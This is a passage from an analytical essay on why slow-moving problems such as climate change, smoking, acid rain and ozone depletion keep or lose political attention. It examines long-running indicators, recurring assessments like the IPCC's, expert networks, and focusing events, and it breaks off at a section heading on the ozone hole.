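These cases suggest six conditions for an indicator to hold attention: the data series is long and unbroken, people trust whoever keeps it, the result can be given as one plain number, what it measures has a demonstrated link to harm, the cause can be identified, and the figures are hard to manipulate.

Only a long series of measurements can separate a trend from ordinary variation. Keeling needed two years of readings to distinguish the trend from seasonal changes, and the British scientists who reported the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985 had measurements going back to the 1950s. The series can have gaps, as American blood lead surveys did, and these did little harm because the laboratories measured lead in comparable ways each time.

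The body that keeps an indicator has to be hard for opponents to accuse of bias, and it has to survive. *Indicators*, a note on Kingdon's framework, points out that cutting the budgets of such bodies makes it harder for activists to create a scandal. Cuts can affect even long-established statistics. In April 2025 the US health department laid off the staff of its Office on Smoking and Health, which had helped run the national survey of teenage tobacco use. Independent records like the pair at Mauna Loa offer some protection, although both depend partly on the US government.

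A single number is easier to remember and leaves less room for argument over which number counts. DeLeo observes that organised interests compete to have their preferred statistic adopted as the measure of a problem. Climate change has many possible measures, including emissions, temperature, sea ice, rainfall and storm losses. Emissions per unit of economic output can fall while the carbon dioxide in the air keeps rising.

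An indicator has to be clearly linked to harm. Doll and Hill supplied that link for smoking. In the acid rain negotiations, European scientists supplied it with the critical load, the amount of acid that a given lake or soil can take without damage. The cause has to be just as clear, or no one in particular has to answer for the trend. Blood lead followed petrol sales closely enough to make the refiners' contribution obvious. Scientists can trace carbon dioxide to coal and oil because these fuels are so old that their radioactive carbon has decayed, so burning them changes the mix of carbon in the air.

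Resistance to manipulation matters most once an indicator starts to cost somebody money. From 1967 the US Federal Trade Commission published tar and nicotine figures for each brand of cigarette, using machines that smoked them in a standard way. Manufacturers added tiny holes to the filters, which diluted the smoke in the machine, but smokers often covered the holes with their fingers or lips. People who switched to these brands also inhaled more deeply. The official tar figures fell and companies advertised "light" cigarettes, but smokers were in about as much danger as before. Keeling's readings are hard to manipulate in this way because no company controls the air over Hawaii.

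### Thirty years without a place on the agenda

The Keeling Curve is also the best evidence against the view that indicators hold attention. The series began in 1958, but climate change did not reach the political agenda until 1988. In his essay on government for the American Institute of Physics, the historian Spencer Weart dates global warming's arrival as a political issue to 1980–1983, which is still more than twenty years after the series began.

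Officials heard about carbon dioxide early. *A History of Unsustainability*, a dissertation on how the US government responded to climate science, says the subject came up at a congressional hearing in the late 1950s, around the time the measurements started. In July 1970 the government's new environmental council warned John Whitaker, an aide to President Nixon, about carbon dioxide and the climate. *Climate Change and the Clean Air Act of 1970* quotes him calling the problem "particularly hairy". Even campaigners knew little about it. The Pulitzer Center's summary of *Losing Earth*, a history of climate politics from 1979 to 1989, says Rafe Pomerance, a lobbyist for Friends of the Earth, came across the greenhouse problem in a government publication in the late 1970s. He was surprised that he and a colleague, who worked on the environment for a living, had never heard of it.

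A defender of indicators can answer that the curve did not yet meet all the conditions. It showed that carbon dioxide was building up, but not that anybody was suffering from it. Average temperatures in the Northern Hemisphere levelled off or fell slightly between the 1940s and the 1970s, and estimates of future warming came from crude models until the National Academy's panel of 1979. Once the 1980s set new temperature records, measured temperatures were rising along with carbon dioxide. This explains a good part of the delay.

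Smoking is harder to explain in the same way. Doll and Hill had demonstrated the harm by the mid-1950s, yet federal health officials only cautioned Americans against "excessive" smoking, and advertising codes remained voluntary. The public already supported stronger measures. Marshall cites a survey, paid for by the tobacco industry, from the day before the Surgeon General's report of January 1964, which found 65% in favour of warning labels and 22% against. Many people had evidently learned of the evidence by then, but it took another push to get Congress involved.

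The later years are also a problem for the indicator view, because federal attention to smoking dropped in the 1970s and 1980s even though smoking rates and death counts appeared regularly. Marshall matched 59 federal tobacco decisions with polls taken since the mid-1960s and found fewer decisions from those two decades than from the 1960s, 1990s or 2000s. His count leaves out the city and state campaigns, where much of the work went on.

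### Indicators against events and feedback

*Explaining Media and Congressional Attention to Global Climate Change, 1969-2005* (Liu, Lindquist and Vedlitz, 2011) is the most direct test of this view. Earlier researchers had linked interest in the climate to hot summers and droughts, but nobody had studied how a long-term indicator affected national attention. Liu and colleagues compared the influence of two indicators on the news media and Congress with that of high-profile international events and feedback from climate science. The indicators were the concentration of carbon dioxide and the US Climate Extremes Index, which tracks how much of the country has had unusual temperatures, drought or rain.

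Their method, vector autoregression, predicts each series from its own recent past and that of the others. This matters because a subject that got coverage last year is likely to get some this year whatever the indicators show, and newspapers and congressional committees also follow each other. A simple comparison of carbon dioxide with news stories would not separate these influences from any effect of carbon dioxide.

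Liu and colleagues found that indicators, events and scientific feedback generally increased attention, but worked differently in the media and in Congress. An indicator that draws journalists' attention may therefore have little effect on legislators, or the reverse. This gives Kingdon better support than he had before, but carbon dioxide rose every year of the study, so its influence is hard to separate from that of anything else that grew steadily over the same period, such as the number of climate scientists or environmental lobbyists.

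The carbon dioxide curve rose smoothly through every slump in climate coverage, so it can't explain why attention went up and down.

People seem to respond more to what they notice themselves than to measured indicators. *Weather, Salience of Climate Change and Congressional Voting* used Google searches as a measure of public interest and found that Americans searched more for climate change when local temperatures were extreme or there was unusually little snow. It also linked unusual weather to how members of Congress voted on environmental questions between 2004 and 2011. A cold, snowy winter presumably doesn't increase interest in the Keeling Curve, even though the carbon dioxide levels it records are as high as ever.

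Knowing the facts doesn't guarantee concern either. Vedlitz, Lindquist and colleagues (2010), in *Utilization of Science-Based Information on Climate Change in Decision Making*, describe a national survey from 2007, a peak year for climate coverage. About 74% of respondents correctly said that burning fossil fuels was the main cause of rising greenhouse gases. Among ten subjects, climate change came fourth in how well informed respondents felt but eighth in how concerned they were, below energy, terrorism and the economy. Only 6.9% of the people the survey tried to reach took part. People who agree to a long interview about climate are probably more interested in it than most, so the wider public may have been even less concerned.

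In *Framing the Problem*, Knaggård (2013) objects that problems in Kingdon's account seem to appear out of indicators and events, when somebody has to interpret the figures and persuade others that they call for action. She calls this person a knowledge broker. From a study of Swedish and international climate policy between 1975 and 2007, she concludes that access to policymakers and persistence were crucial, and that the quality of the knowledge did not necessarily matter most. In Sweden the leading broker was the meteorologist Bert Bolin, who had close ties to the Social Democratic government. Official committees gave him and other scientists a regular place to meet civil servants and politicians, and their way of describing the problem spread from there.

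Government analysts acted as brokers for the blood lead data too. They compared the survey results with petrol sales and took the comparison to the EPA while officials were deciding whether to loosen an existing limit on lead in petrol. By contrast, no government was proposing to limit carbon dioxide when Whitaker read about it in 1970.

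## The view that recurring scientific assessments hold attention

The analysts who took the blood lead results to the EPA did so once, at a lucky moment, whereas an assessment body brings findings to policymakers on a schedule, usually every few years. A curve like Keeling's looks much the same from one year to the next, but a new report gives ministers something to answer and journalists something to cover. The best evidence for this view is the record of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the Surgeon General's reports on smoking and the assessments under the ozone treaty. The main evidence against it is the American acid rain programme.

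### How the IPCC produces a report

The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme set up the IPCC in 1988, and 195 governments belong to it. Hundreds of volunteer scientists review published research and write three volumes, on the physical science, on impacts and adaptation, and on cutting emissions, and then a shorter synthesis. The IPCC does no research of its own. Full assessments came out in 1990, 1995, 2001, 2007, 2013–14 and 2021–23.

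The IPCC's *Preparing Reports* describes the early steps. A scoping meeting drafts an outline, and the member governments agree on the scope, schedule and budget. Governments, observer organisations and the bureau, a committee of scientists elected by the governments, then list possible authors. The bureau for each volume chooses from these lists and may add people it knows from their publications. Under IPCC (2018) rules, it should aim for a range of scientific views and at least one author from a developing country, normally two or more.

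The drafts go through three rounds of review. Any expert in the subject can register to comment on the first draft. Experts and governments then comment on the second draft and on a draft of the short summary for policymakers. In the third round, governments comment on the final version of that summary. The authors have to reply in writing to every comment on the first two drafts, and the IPCC publishes the comments and replies along with the report. The sixth assessment received 206,478 comments, according to an IPCC (2024) fact sheet.

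Finally, government delegates and authors meet to approve the summary line by line, by consensus. The authors check that each change agrees with the underlying chapters, so delegates can soften or drop a sentence but are not supposed to add one the science does not support. EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text* reports that at the session on the 2023 synthesis, Finland wanted to name fossil fuels as the root cause of climate change, but Saudi Arabia objected and the line was left out of the summary. The long chapters need only "acceptance", meaning that governments regard them as balanced without having discussed each line.

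This procedure makes the summaries cautious, but it also makes it hard for delegates to dispute at a climate summit what they have already approved. According to *Weltklimarat kann weiterarbeiten* (2026), a German news agency report in the Rhein-Zeitung, findings that governments have adopted count as a factual basis that all governments recognise.

The IPCC's review process missed an error in its 2007 assessment, which claimed without a sound source that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. The mistake became a scandal in early 2010, and the InterAcademy Council, which represents national science academies, reviewed the IPCC's methods that year. In 2011 the IPCC adopted a procedure for correcting errors and a conflict-of-interest policy.

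### The dispute over the seventh assessment

The seventh assessment began in July 2023, and by December 2026 governments still had not agreed on when to publish it. They are arguing about the global stocktake, a review of collective progress under the Paris Agreement that ends at the climate summit in late 2028. According to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026), six meetings in a row have failed to settle the timetable, the latest in Addis Ababa in October.

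Many developed countries, small island states and the least developed countries want all three volumes out in time for the summit. *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues* (Basu, 2026) lists Saudi Arabia, Russia, India, China and Kenya among those asking for more time. They argue that a rushed schedule would weaken the review and exclude scientists from poorer countries, some of whom struggle to publish in time or to take leave for unpaid work. Joyce Kimutai, who represents Kenya, says in *Inside the deadlock at the world's top climate science body* (2026) that a very quick process "wouldn't be inclusive".

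Their critics suspect that countries that sell fossil fuels want the stocktake to go ahead without the latest science. That may explain Saudi Arabia's position, but it doesn't fit Kenya's well. According to Asianet Newsable's *Deadlock Over Climate Science Schedule Raises Fresh Questions* (2026), Zambia suggested that the panel could meet the 2028 date and still protect developing countries by avoiding overlapping reviews and giving their scientists more support.

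The Addis Ababa meeting narrowed the choice to four timetables, set out in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026). Two would publish all three volumes by October 2028. The third would delay the last volume until February 2029, and the fourth would delay the second and third volumes until April and July 2029. Bomzan also notes that the technical phase of the stocktake ends in June 2028. Under all four timetables, only the first volume would be out by then, so even on the fastest, ministers at the summit would receive the other two without the experts having worked through them first.

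The same meeting also failed to agree on a budget, after the United States, the panel's largest funder, had withdrawn. Governments met again online in early December and agreed on a budget for 2027, but put off the timetable until a March 2027 meeting in Singapore. Jim Skea, the IPCC's chair, had warned that publishing in time for the stocktake would require a decision by the end of 2026. Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) quotes Robert Vautard, a co-chair of the physical science volume, calling the IPCC's announcement "misleading" because work can continue only "under very difficult conditions". UA.News' *Климатическая группа ООН отложила финансирование ключевых встреч* (2026), citing Climate Home News, reports that governments also put off funding for some of the meetings that the main reports depend on.

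The dispute is some evidence that the assessments matter, at least inside the negotiations, since governments would hardly spend nearly three years fighting over the date of a report they expected to have no effect. It also shows a weakness in the view that a schedule holds attention, because governments must agree to the IPCC's schedule and may prefer less attention.

### Smoking reports that the law requires

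In 1962 Luther Terry, the US Surgeon General and the government's chief spokesman on public health, began to assemble a committee on smoking. He let the tobacco industry and health organisations strike names from the candidate list, and he excluded anyone who had already taken a public position. The ten members, about half of them smokers, reviewed more than 7,000 articles. Terry released their report on Saturday 11 January 1964, when the stock market was closed and the Sunday papers had space. The committee concluded that smoking causes lung cancer in men and that the danger justified "appropriate remedial action".

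Most of the science was already familiar from Doll and Hill and the researchers who followed them. The committee added the government's name and a procedure the cigarette companies had agreed to. In Gallup polls, the share of Americans who believed smoking caused cancer rose from 44% in 1958 to 78% in 1968, though ten years of news and the warning labels must also have contributed. Behaviour changed less. Cigarettes sold per adult fell by about 3% in 1964 and then rose for two years.

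The 1965 labelling law, weak in most respects, also required the health department to report to Congress on smoking every year. The early reports were mostly updates. From 1980, each one usually took a single theme, such as women, cancer or heart disease, and the reports on second-hand smoke (1986) and nicotine addiction (1988) became the best known. The changing themes gave reporters something new each time, although the message that smoking kills had not changed.

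The Surgeon General's reports on smoking did not keep Congress interested in the 1970s and 1980s, although they came out almost every year. They were more useful to city councils, employers and lawyers, who could cite an official finding instead of arguing about the science themselves. Since 1990 the gaps between reports have often been two years or more. The Office on Smoking and Health, which prepared them, has lost its staff, so it is unclear who would write the next one.

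### The ozone assessments

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 ozone treaty, requires its members to review their controls at least every four years, using reports from three expert panels. The panels cover the science of the ozone layer, the effects of ultraviolet light, and technology and costs. Governments suggest the questions but, unlike at the IPCC, do not approve the text line by line.

These reports feed directly into a decision the same governments must make, and the early ones led to quick changes. The original treaty required governments only to halve the main chemicals by the end of the 1990s. After the 1989 assessment, governments agreed in London to phase them out by 2000, and after the 1991 assessment they moved the date for rich countries to 1996. The technology panel mattered as much as the scientific one because its members, many from industry engineering, could tell delegates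 which uses already had substitutes. Cheaper substitutes also made it easier to agree, so the assessments were not the only cause.

The assessments still catch problems. In May 2018 scientists led by Stephen Montzka of NOAA reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical used in foam, had been rising for several years. That year's assessment presented the finding to the treaty's members, and other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China. By the 2022 assessment the emissions had fallen again, though few people outside the field had followed the episode.

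The 2066 date for Antarctic recovery comes from the 2022 edition, whose main findings the UN presented in January 2023. The treaty's members asked the panels to deliver the next edition by the end of 2026 and plan to discuss it in 2027.

### A test for influence

*Global Environmental Assessments* (2006), edited by Ronald Mitchell, William Clark, David Cash and Nancy Dickson, examines why some assessments change what people do while many others have little effect. It compares cases including climate change, acid rain and toxic chemicals, and finds that an assessment tends to have influence when its users see it as salient, credible and legitimate. "Salient" here means relevant to a decision the user faces, which is different from the public salience that polls measure. An assessment is credible if users believe its facts and methods are sound, and legitimate if they think the process was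 fair and took account of their interests and knowledge.

Particular users make these judgements, so a report can satisfy one audience and not another. Frank Biermann's chapter on India found that officials and experts there distrusted early international climate assessments, partly because few Indians had taken part in them. Improving one quality can also weaken another. A shorter summary may be more relevant to ministers but less credible to scientists, and a slower process may be fairer but miss the decision it was meant to inform. The IPCC's timetable dispute is an example, with one side stressing relevance to the stocktake and the other fairness to developing countries.

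Terry's committee did well on all three counts. The industry's veto made it hard to call the process unfair, its members were more credible because they had not taken public positions, and the Federal Trade Commission was ready to propose warning labels as soon as the report came out. The ozone panels also did well, mainly because their readers had to vote on new controls.

The test is easier to apply afterwards than in advance. If governments ignore a report, one can always say they must have found it irrelevant or unfair, so the explanation can become circular. The test is more useful when something about the process, such as who took part or when the report was due, suggests the result beforehand.

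### An assessment that came too late

Congress created the National Acid Precipitation Assessment Program in 1980 and gave it ten years to determine the effects of acid rain. The program spent more than $500 million and employed many of the best researchers in the field. While it was running, the Reagan administration cited the unfinished research as a reason not to cut emissions.

The programme published an interim assessment in 1987. Its summary counted a lake as acidic only below a pH of 5, although less acidic water can harm some fish. Many scientists thought the summary played down the damage described in the report's chapters, and the director left soon afterwards. Campaigners and some members of Congress then had a reason to distrust the programme's later work.

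President Bush signed the Clean Air Act amendments in November 1990, and the programme's final integrated assessment came out a year later. The findings were known in outline by 1990, but by then Congress was bargaining over which states and power companies would pay. The programme had organised most of its work around scientific disciplines and had little ready on what legislators were debating, such as the benefits of cutting sulphur dioxide by ten million tons a year. Its oversight board concluded in 1991 that a programme of this kind should put assessment ahead of research.

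The assessment's findings, as well as its lateness, may have been a problem. The scientists found that about 4% of lakes in the sensitive regions they surveyed were acidic, and that forests were mostly healthy, apart from red spruce at high altitude. An earlier report with those findings might have weakened the bill. In December 1990 the CBS programme *60 Minutes* asked why Congress had given the findings so little attention. People who treat assessments simply as a way of sustaining concern tend to forget that a careful assessment can find that a problem is smaller than the public fears.

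The programme affected the law through its emissions data rather than its conclusions. The 1990 act, which set how much each power plant could emit, refers by name to the programme's inventory of 1985 emissions. Congress also kept the programme going and asked for a report every four years. The reports came out less often, the last in 2011, and got little notice.

### News coverage and borrowed authority

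IPCC reports produce a burst of news stories, but the size of the burst depends heavily on what else is happening. The fourth assessment came out in 2007, a peak year for climate coverage, when Al Gore's film was still recent and he and the IPCC shared the Nobel Peace Prize. The fifth came out in 2013 and 2014, when coverage was low. The first volume of the sixth appeared in August 2021, and coverage reached its record that autumn, around the Glasgow summit. The second appeared on 28 February 2022, four days after Russia invaded Ukraine, and competed with the war for space in the news. The IPCC followed much the same procedure each time, so the reports alone can't explain the differences in coverage.

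The subject of a volume also affects how much attention it gets. Saffron O'Neill and colleagues (2015) compared British and American coverage of the fifth assessment in newspapers, on television and on Twitter. The physical science volume drew more attention than the later ones, although those cover the impacts on people and the choices open to governments. This may be partly because it came out first.

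The IPCC has an advantage over an indicator because it attaches a level of confidence to each main finding, and that level has risen. In 1995 it reported a "discernible human influence" on the climate. In 2007 it said people had very likely caused most of the recent warming, in 2013 it said extremely likely, and in 2021 it called human influence "unequivocal". Each increase gave reporters a new headline about the same problem. The 2021 wording leaves no higher level of confidence to report, so the IPCC will need other news in later assessments.

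How other people use the reports seems to matter more than the coverage on the day of release. *Inside the deadlock* notes that IPCC assessments have informed every major UN climate agreement for three decades, and *The Politics of Approval* describes how ministers' speeches, media coverage and campaign groups' reports reuse sentences and figures from the summaries. For example, the October 2018 special report on 1.5 °C of warming estimated that carbon dioxide emissions would have to fall by about 45% between 2010 and 2030 to stay near that limit. Campaigners turned this into "twelve years" to act, a simplification that some of the scientists disliked, and Greta Thunberg cited the IPCC for it at Davos in January 2019.

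Courts have used the reports in the same way. The environmental group Urgenda sued the Dutch government for doing too little about emissions. The fourth assessment had indicated that rich countries would need to cut emissions by 25% to 40% between 1990 and 2020 to have a good chance of keeping warming below 2 °C. In December 2019, twelve years after that assessment came out, the Dutch Supreme Court relied on that range when it upheld an order for the government to cut emissions by at least 25% by the end of 2020.

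## The view that expert networks can do without public attention

The Dutch judges relied on the IPCC's figures because campaigners had brought those figures to court. Experts can also reach a government directly, when officials who don't understand a problem ask them what to do. If such advice is enough, governments could make progress on a slow problem while the public ignores it, and the loss of interest that Downs described would matter much less.

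### Haas's argument

In *Introduction*, the opening essay of a journal issue on expert networks, the political scientist Peter Haas (1992) calls such a network an epistemic community. Its members have recognised expertise and share values that give them a reason to act, beliefs about what causes the problem, standards for judging evidence, and a policy aim. This distinguishes it from a profession such as economics, which has common methods but no common goal, and from a campaign group, whose members may disagree about what causes the harm they oppose. Haas also thinks that members of an epistemic community would withdraw from the debate if new evidence undermined their causal beliefs, which an interest group would not do.

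Haas argues that governments often don't know their own interests, contrary to what most theories of international relations assume. In his account, a minister facing an invisible gas or a chain of ecological effects can't tell whether the country would gain or lose from a treaty. Experts who explain the causes therefore also influence what the government thinks it wants. Some of these experts take posts in ministries and international secretariats, where their ideas can outlast the alarm that first got them a hearing.

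Haas developed the argument from the case of the Mediterranean. In the mid-1970s, governments there worried mostly about oil from tankers. Ecologists working with the UN Environment Programme thought that sewage, rivers and factories did more damage, and the programme gave national laboratories equipment and training to measure this pollution. The countries signed a treaty in Barcelona in 1976 and extended it to pollution from land in 1980. Haas found stronger controls where these scientists had gained influence inside government. Even Algeria, whose leaders had thought pollution control would hold back industry, changed its position. The public had little to do with these changes. They did not clean up the whole sea, and much of the coast stayed polluted.

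Haas concedes that officials often turn to experts only after a crisis or shock, and that leaders may consult them to justify a decision or delay one. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, adds that most later research focused narrowly on scientists and examined single cases. A researcher who studies only a success learns little about when experts fail. Acid rain is a better test because many governments received the same evidence over several decades and reacted very differently.

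### From a Swedish newspaper to a treaty

Burning coal and oil releases sulphur dioxide, which turns into sulphuric acid in the air and falls in rain and snow. The English chemist Robert Angus Smith described acid rain around Manchester in 1852. A century later, Eville Gorham and his colleagues worked out much of its effect on lakes and soils, but their work met what Gorham called a "thundering silence". Grennfelt, Engleryd and colleagues (2019), in *Acid rain and air pollution*, a history by scientists who took part in much of it, date the end of this neglect to October 1967, when the Swedish scientist Svante Odén published a newspaper article called "An Insidious Chemical Warfare Among the Nations of Europe". A full scientific report followed in 1968.

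Odén could show a trend because Swedish scientists had been collecting rainwater since 1947 to find out how much it fertilised crops. Their network had spread across Europe in the 1950s, and he had added a Scandinavian network for lakes and rivers in 1961. His claim that foreign sulphur was killing Swedish fish attracted a lot of interest in Sweden, much of it critical, according to *A chronology of global air quality*.

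Within weeks a Swedish minister raised the matter at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, at first without success. Members of its air pollution committee thought sulphur was a local nuisance that taller chimneys would solve. The Swedish delegate, Göran Persson, reminded them that instruments on other continents had detected radioactivity from Chinese nuclear tests. If fallout could travel that far, so could sulphur, and the committee agreed to look into it.

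Sweden also prepared a case study, led by the meteorologist Bert Bolin, for the 1972 UN conference in Stockholm. The study estimated that half of Swedish lakes and rivers would reach a critical level of acidity within fifty years if emissions kept growing as they had. Meanwhile, eleven countries joined an OECD project that combined emission records, measurements and weather models. Its main product was a set of "blame matrices", tables showing how much of the sulphur landing in each country came from each of the others. The project concluded in 1977 that emissions elsewhere in Europe measurably affected the air in every European country. A permanent monitoring programme, EMEP, began the same year, with modelling centres in Norway and Moscow.

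Governments from both sides of the Iron Curtain signed the Convention on Long-range Transboundary Air Pollution in 1979. They did so partly because experts agreed, but also because the Soviet Union wanted cooperation with the West and air pollution was a fairly safe subject. The convention also required no specific cuts, as West Germany and Britain, the largest sulphur emitters in Western Europe, had resisted anything firmer. With little public interest outside Scandinavia, the experts had obtained a treaty, a monitoring network and regular meetings, but had not yet reduced emissions.

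### Forest dieback

In 1980 the German soil scientist Bernhard Ulrich warned that acid rain threatened Europe's forests. He argued from long-term experiments in the Solling hills that sulphur was changing the chemistry of the soil and releasing aluminium, which is toxic to tree roots. Der Spiegel's *Forest Dieback, Spiegel Article Series* (1981) brought the warning to a mass audience that autumn, and in it experts described a "time bomb" in the woods. Germans called the phenomenon *Waldsterben*, the dying of the forest.

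West Germany announced its change of position at a conference in Stockholm in June 1982. According to *Warnungen in den Medien vor „Waldsterben und saurem Regen“* (German History in Documents and Images), forest damage, which politicians had long ignored, became a central issue in the 1983 election campaign. The Greens entered the federal parliament that March. That year the government also ordered large power stations to remove most of the sulphur from their smoke, and sulphur emissions from German power stations fell by more than three-quarters by the end of the decade. West Germany also joined the countries pressing for a common 30% cut, which became the convention's first sulphur protocol in 1985.

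Britain had the same monitoring data and access to the scientists, but did not sign. Jackman's *Ten billion dying trees*, a newspaper report from April 1982, describes the anger of European environmentalists when the British environment secretary, Michael Heseltine, refused to attend the Stockholm conference. According to *Transboundary Air Pollution in Europe* (1983), British officials did not regard acidification as a serious problem in their own country.

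This contrast favours the objection that public alarm, not expert advice, changed German policy. The Independent attributes the 1983 law to pressure from environmentalists. Sprinz and Wahl similarly argue in *Reversing Course* that damage at home had to become a political issue in Germany before the government acted, and that the government then used international talks mainly to get other countries to follow.

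The alarm also went beyond the evidence. A large Norwegian research programme of the 1970s had linked acid rain to the death of salmon and trout but found no significant effect on forests. German surveys found trees losing needles and leaves, but scientists could not establish that acid rain was the only cause, or always the main one. Most of the forests survived, and it is still uncertain how much the cuts helped. Bonn had responded much less to the better-established harm to Scandinavian fish than to the doubtful harm to German trees.

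Haas can answer that the alarm started with an expert, and he accepts that scientific findings can themselves create a shock. This reply has some merit, since reporters could hardly have blamed sulphur for sick trees without Ulrich. But the network had been giving Bonn similar advice for a decade, and what had changed was that voters now cared.

### Critical loads and the RAINS model

The 30% cut was easy to understand, but it was not derived from what lakes or forests needed. Negotiators and companies wanted a sounder basis, and scientists offered the critical load, a yearly limit on the pollution that lands on a given place (deposition).

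To find a critical load, scientists first choose what to protect, such as trout in a lake or the roots of a spruce. They then choose a chemical limit that stands in for the damage, such as the ratio of aluminium to calcium in soil water. Finally, they work out how much acid the place can receive every year without crossing that limit. The calculation accounts for the minerals and dust that neutralise acid and the nutrients that leave with harvested timber. Limestone soils neutralise a lot of acid, while granite soils neutralise very little. *The use of critical loads in emission reduction agreements in Europe* locates the most sensitive areas mainly in the north and centre of the continent. In 1988 the convention's governing body decided that new talks on sulphur and nitrogen should start from critical loads, and asked every member to map its own.

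The maps showed where too much acid was falling but not who should cut. That required a computer model, the Regional Acidification Information and Simulation model, or RAINS. Researchers began building it in 1983 at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis near Vienna, which scientific organisations from both East and West funded. The model works in five steps:

1. It estimates each country's emissions from its energy use, industry and existing controls.
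2. It lists the ways each country could cut further, and what each would cost.
3. It uses the blame matrices to work out where the remaining pollution lands.
4. It compares the deposition in each square of a map of Europe with the critical loads there.
5. It can also run in reverse, so that negotiators set a target for the environment and the model searches for the cheapest set of cuts that meets it.

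Reaching the critical load at once was impossible or far too expensive for most sensitive places, so negotiators aimed to close a fixed share of the gap between current deposition and the critical load. If *D* is current deposition, *L* the critical load and *s* the share, the target is *D* − *s*(*D* − *L*).

In a hypothetical example, a lake district receives 2.5 grams of sulphur per square metre a year and can tolerate 0.5. Closing 60% of the 2.0-gram gap would cut deposition by 1.2 grams, to 1.3, which is still well above what the lakes can tolerate.

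Suppose two countries each emit 1,000 kilotonnes of sulphur. Country A is upwind and accounts for 1.5 grams of the deposition, B accounts for 0.5, and the remaining 0.5 comes from elsewhere. Each can cut emissions at €500 a tonne. If both cut by 60%, deposition falls by 0.9 + 0.3 = 1.2 grams at a cost of €600 million. If A alone cuts by 80%, deposition falls by the same 1.2 grams for €400 million. The model makes this kind of comparison, although real costs rise as a country uses up its cheap options and the model has to meet targets for hundreds of squares at once.

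The example also shows why ministers were reluctant. The cheaper plan makes A pay for everything, while the uniform cut looks fair. Hordijk and Amann (2007), in *How Science and Policy Combined to Combat Air Pollution Problems*, recall that negotiators had been set on a uniform 60% cut and slowly accepted unequal ones after seeing sample calculations. In 1992 the negotiators asked the institute for a range of scenarios, including one in which the share of ecosystems receiving more sulphur than they could tolerate fell from 30% in 1990 to 7%. With small changes, that scenario became the basis of the second sulphur protocol, signed in Oslo in 1994. Hordijk and Amann estimate that the protocol saved several billion euros a year compared with the uniform cut. Both led work on the model, so they have an interest in its success, but the method was used again in the 1999 Gothenburg Protocol, which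 covered four pollutants.

### The American route

The United States also stayed out of the 1985 protocol. It made its big cut in sulfur emissions through the Clean Air Act amendments of 1990, which Congress passed without waiting for the government's scientific assessment. Members of Congress had toured European research sites beforehand, so the expert network had some influence, but political bargaining determined the size of the cut.

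The law capped sulphur dioxide from power stations at about 9 million tons a year, roughly half the 1980 level, with a first stage in 1995 and a stricter one in 2000. The government gave each plant allowances to emit one ton each, mostly free and based on how much fuel the plant had burned in the past. Companies that could cut emissions cheaply could sell or save their spare allowances, while those that could not had to buy more. Monitors in the chimneys recorded emissions continuously. A plant that exceeded its allowances paid a fine of $2,000 a ton and had to make up the difference the next year. Emissions fell below the final cap in 2007, at a much lower cost than most forecasts had predicted, partly because cheaper rail freight brought low-sulphur coal from Wyoming.

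Economists had promoted tradable permits since the 1960s, and some helped the White House design the scheme. They fit Haas's description quite well, because they had a method ready when politicians wanted a law. Unlike RAINS, the American scheme ignored location, so a ton counted the same whether it drifted towards sensitive lakes or out to sea.

### How much public attention it took

The acid rain case does not support the claim that experts can do without the public. Public alarm was needed to get the first expensive cuts in West Germany, the country whose change of position mattered most. But the alarm lasted only a few years and was strongest in a handful of countries. By the time governments signed the Oslo protocol, acid rain had left the front pages, and the expert network had used the quiet years to obtain more precise commitments.

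These commitments may have required little beyond what governments would have done anyway. Sulphur emissions in Eastern Europe fell substantially only when industry collapsed around 1990. Britain's fell in the 1990s largely because its newly privatised power companies switched from coal to gas. Sprinz and Wahl note that cutting sulphur was comparatively cheap for Germany, which suggests that experts succeed mainly where the costs are bearable. That objection is somewhat weaker because the experts used RAINS to find cheaper ways to make the cuts.

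Ammonia, which comes mainly from manure and fertiliser, also acidifies soils, and the Gothenburg Protocol covered it using the same scientists and models. But no magazine frightened the public about ammonia as Der Spiegel did about sulphur. European sulphur dioxide emissions have fallen by 80% or more since their peak, while ammonia emissions had fallen by only 20–30% when Grennfelt and colleagues wrote. They blame slow progress on air pollution partly on lobbying by industry and agriculture, and partly on politicians who still don't treat it as a priority.

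## The view that symbolic events bring attention back

*Der Spiegel*'s series on the dying forests was a symbolic event that moved West German politicians in a way ten years of sulphur measurements had not. Many political scientists think such events bring slow problems back onto the agenda after the public has lost interest. The ozone hole is the most famous example, although its effect on the ozone treaty is harder to establish than most people assume.

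### Focusing events and policy windows

The political scientist Thomas Birkland defines a focusing event as one that is sudden, fairly rare and harmful to a particular place or group, and that the public and officials learn of at about the same time. The last condition matters because officials and lobbyists usually hear of a problem before the public does and can describe it in terms that suit them, but a disaster takes away that head start.

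Kingdon thought an event could open a policy window, a short period in which people who already have a proposal can get a hearing for it. Some windows open on schedule, as when a law is about to expire, and others open by surprise. They close when officials believe they have dealt with the problem, when the event leaves the news, or when nobody has a workable proposal ready. He thought events had little effect alone. According to a summary of his book on MIT OpenCourseWare, he found that powerful symbols mostly reinforce existing concerns.

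Birkland's *After Disaster* compares earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland 1998) reports that most such events change which issues dominate a policy field, and that interest groups then try to widen the argument or contain it. The result depends partly on who is already working on the subject. American seismologists and engineers wanted a federal earthquake programme and could use each earthquake to argue for it, whereas for a long time no comparable group pushed for action on hurricanes. When the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in March 1989, Congress had been arguing over bills on oil spill liability for well over a decade, and it passed one the next year. The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 got at least as much attention, but supporters and opponents of nuclear power drew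 opposite lessons from it.

### Disasters, images and testimony

A slow problem seldom causes a disaster that fits Birkland's definition. A drought or flood may fit, but it could have happened anyway, and scientists can usually say only that the slow problem made it more likely or more severe. So campaigners and scientists often depend on images and testimony instead.

An image can show a condition that has existed for years, and it becomes news on the day it is published. In testimony, a person with some standing makes a claim before an official audience. Organisers can choose the speaker and the date and invite the cameras, but the testimony's force depends on whether people trust the speaker. Unlike an earthquake, an image or a hearing needs someone like Knaggård's knowledge broker to prepare it and take it to the right people.

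### How scientists found the ozone hole

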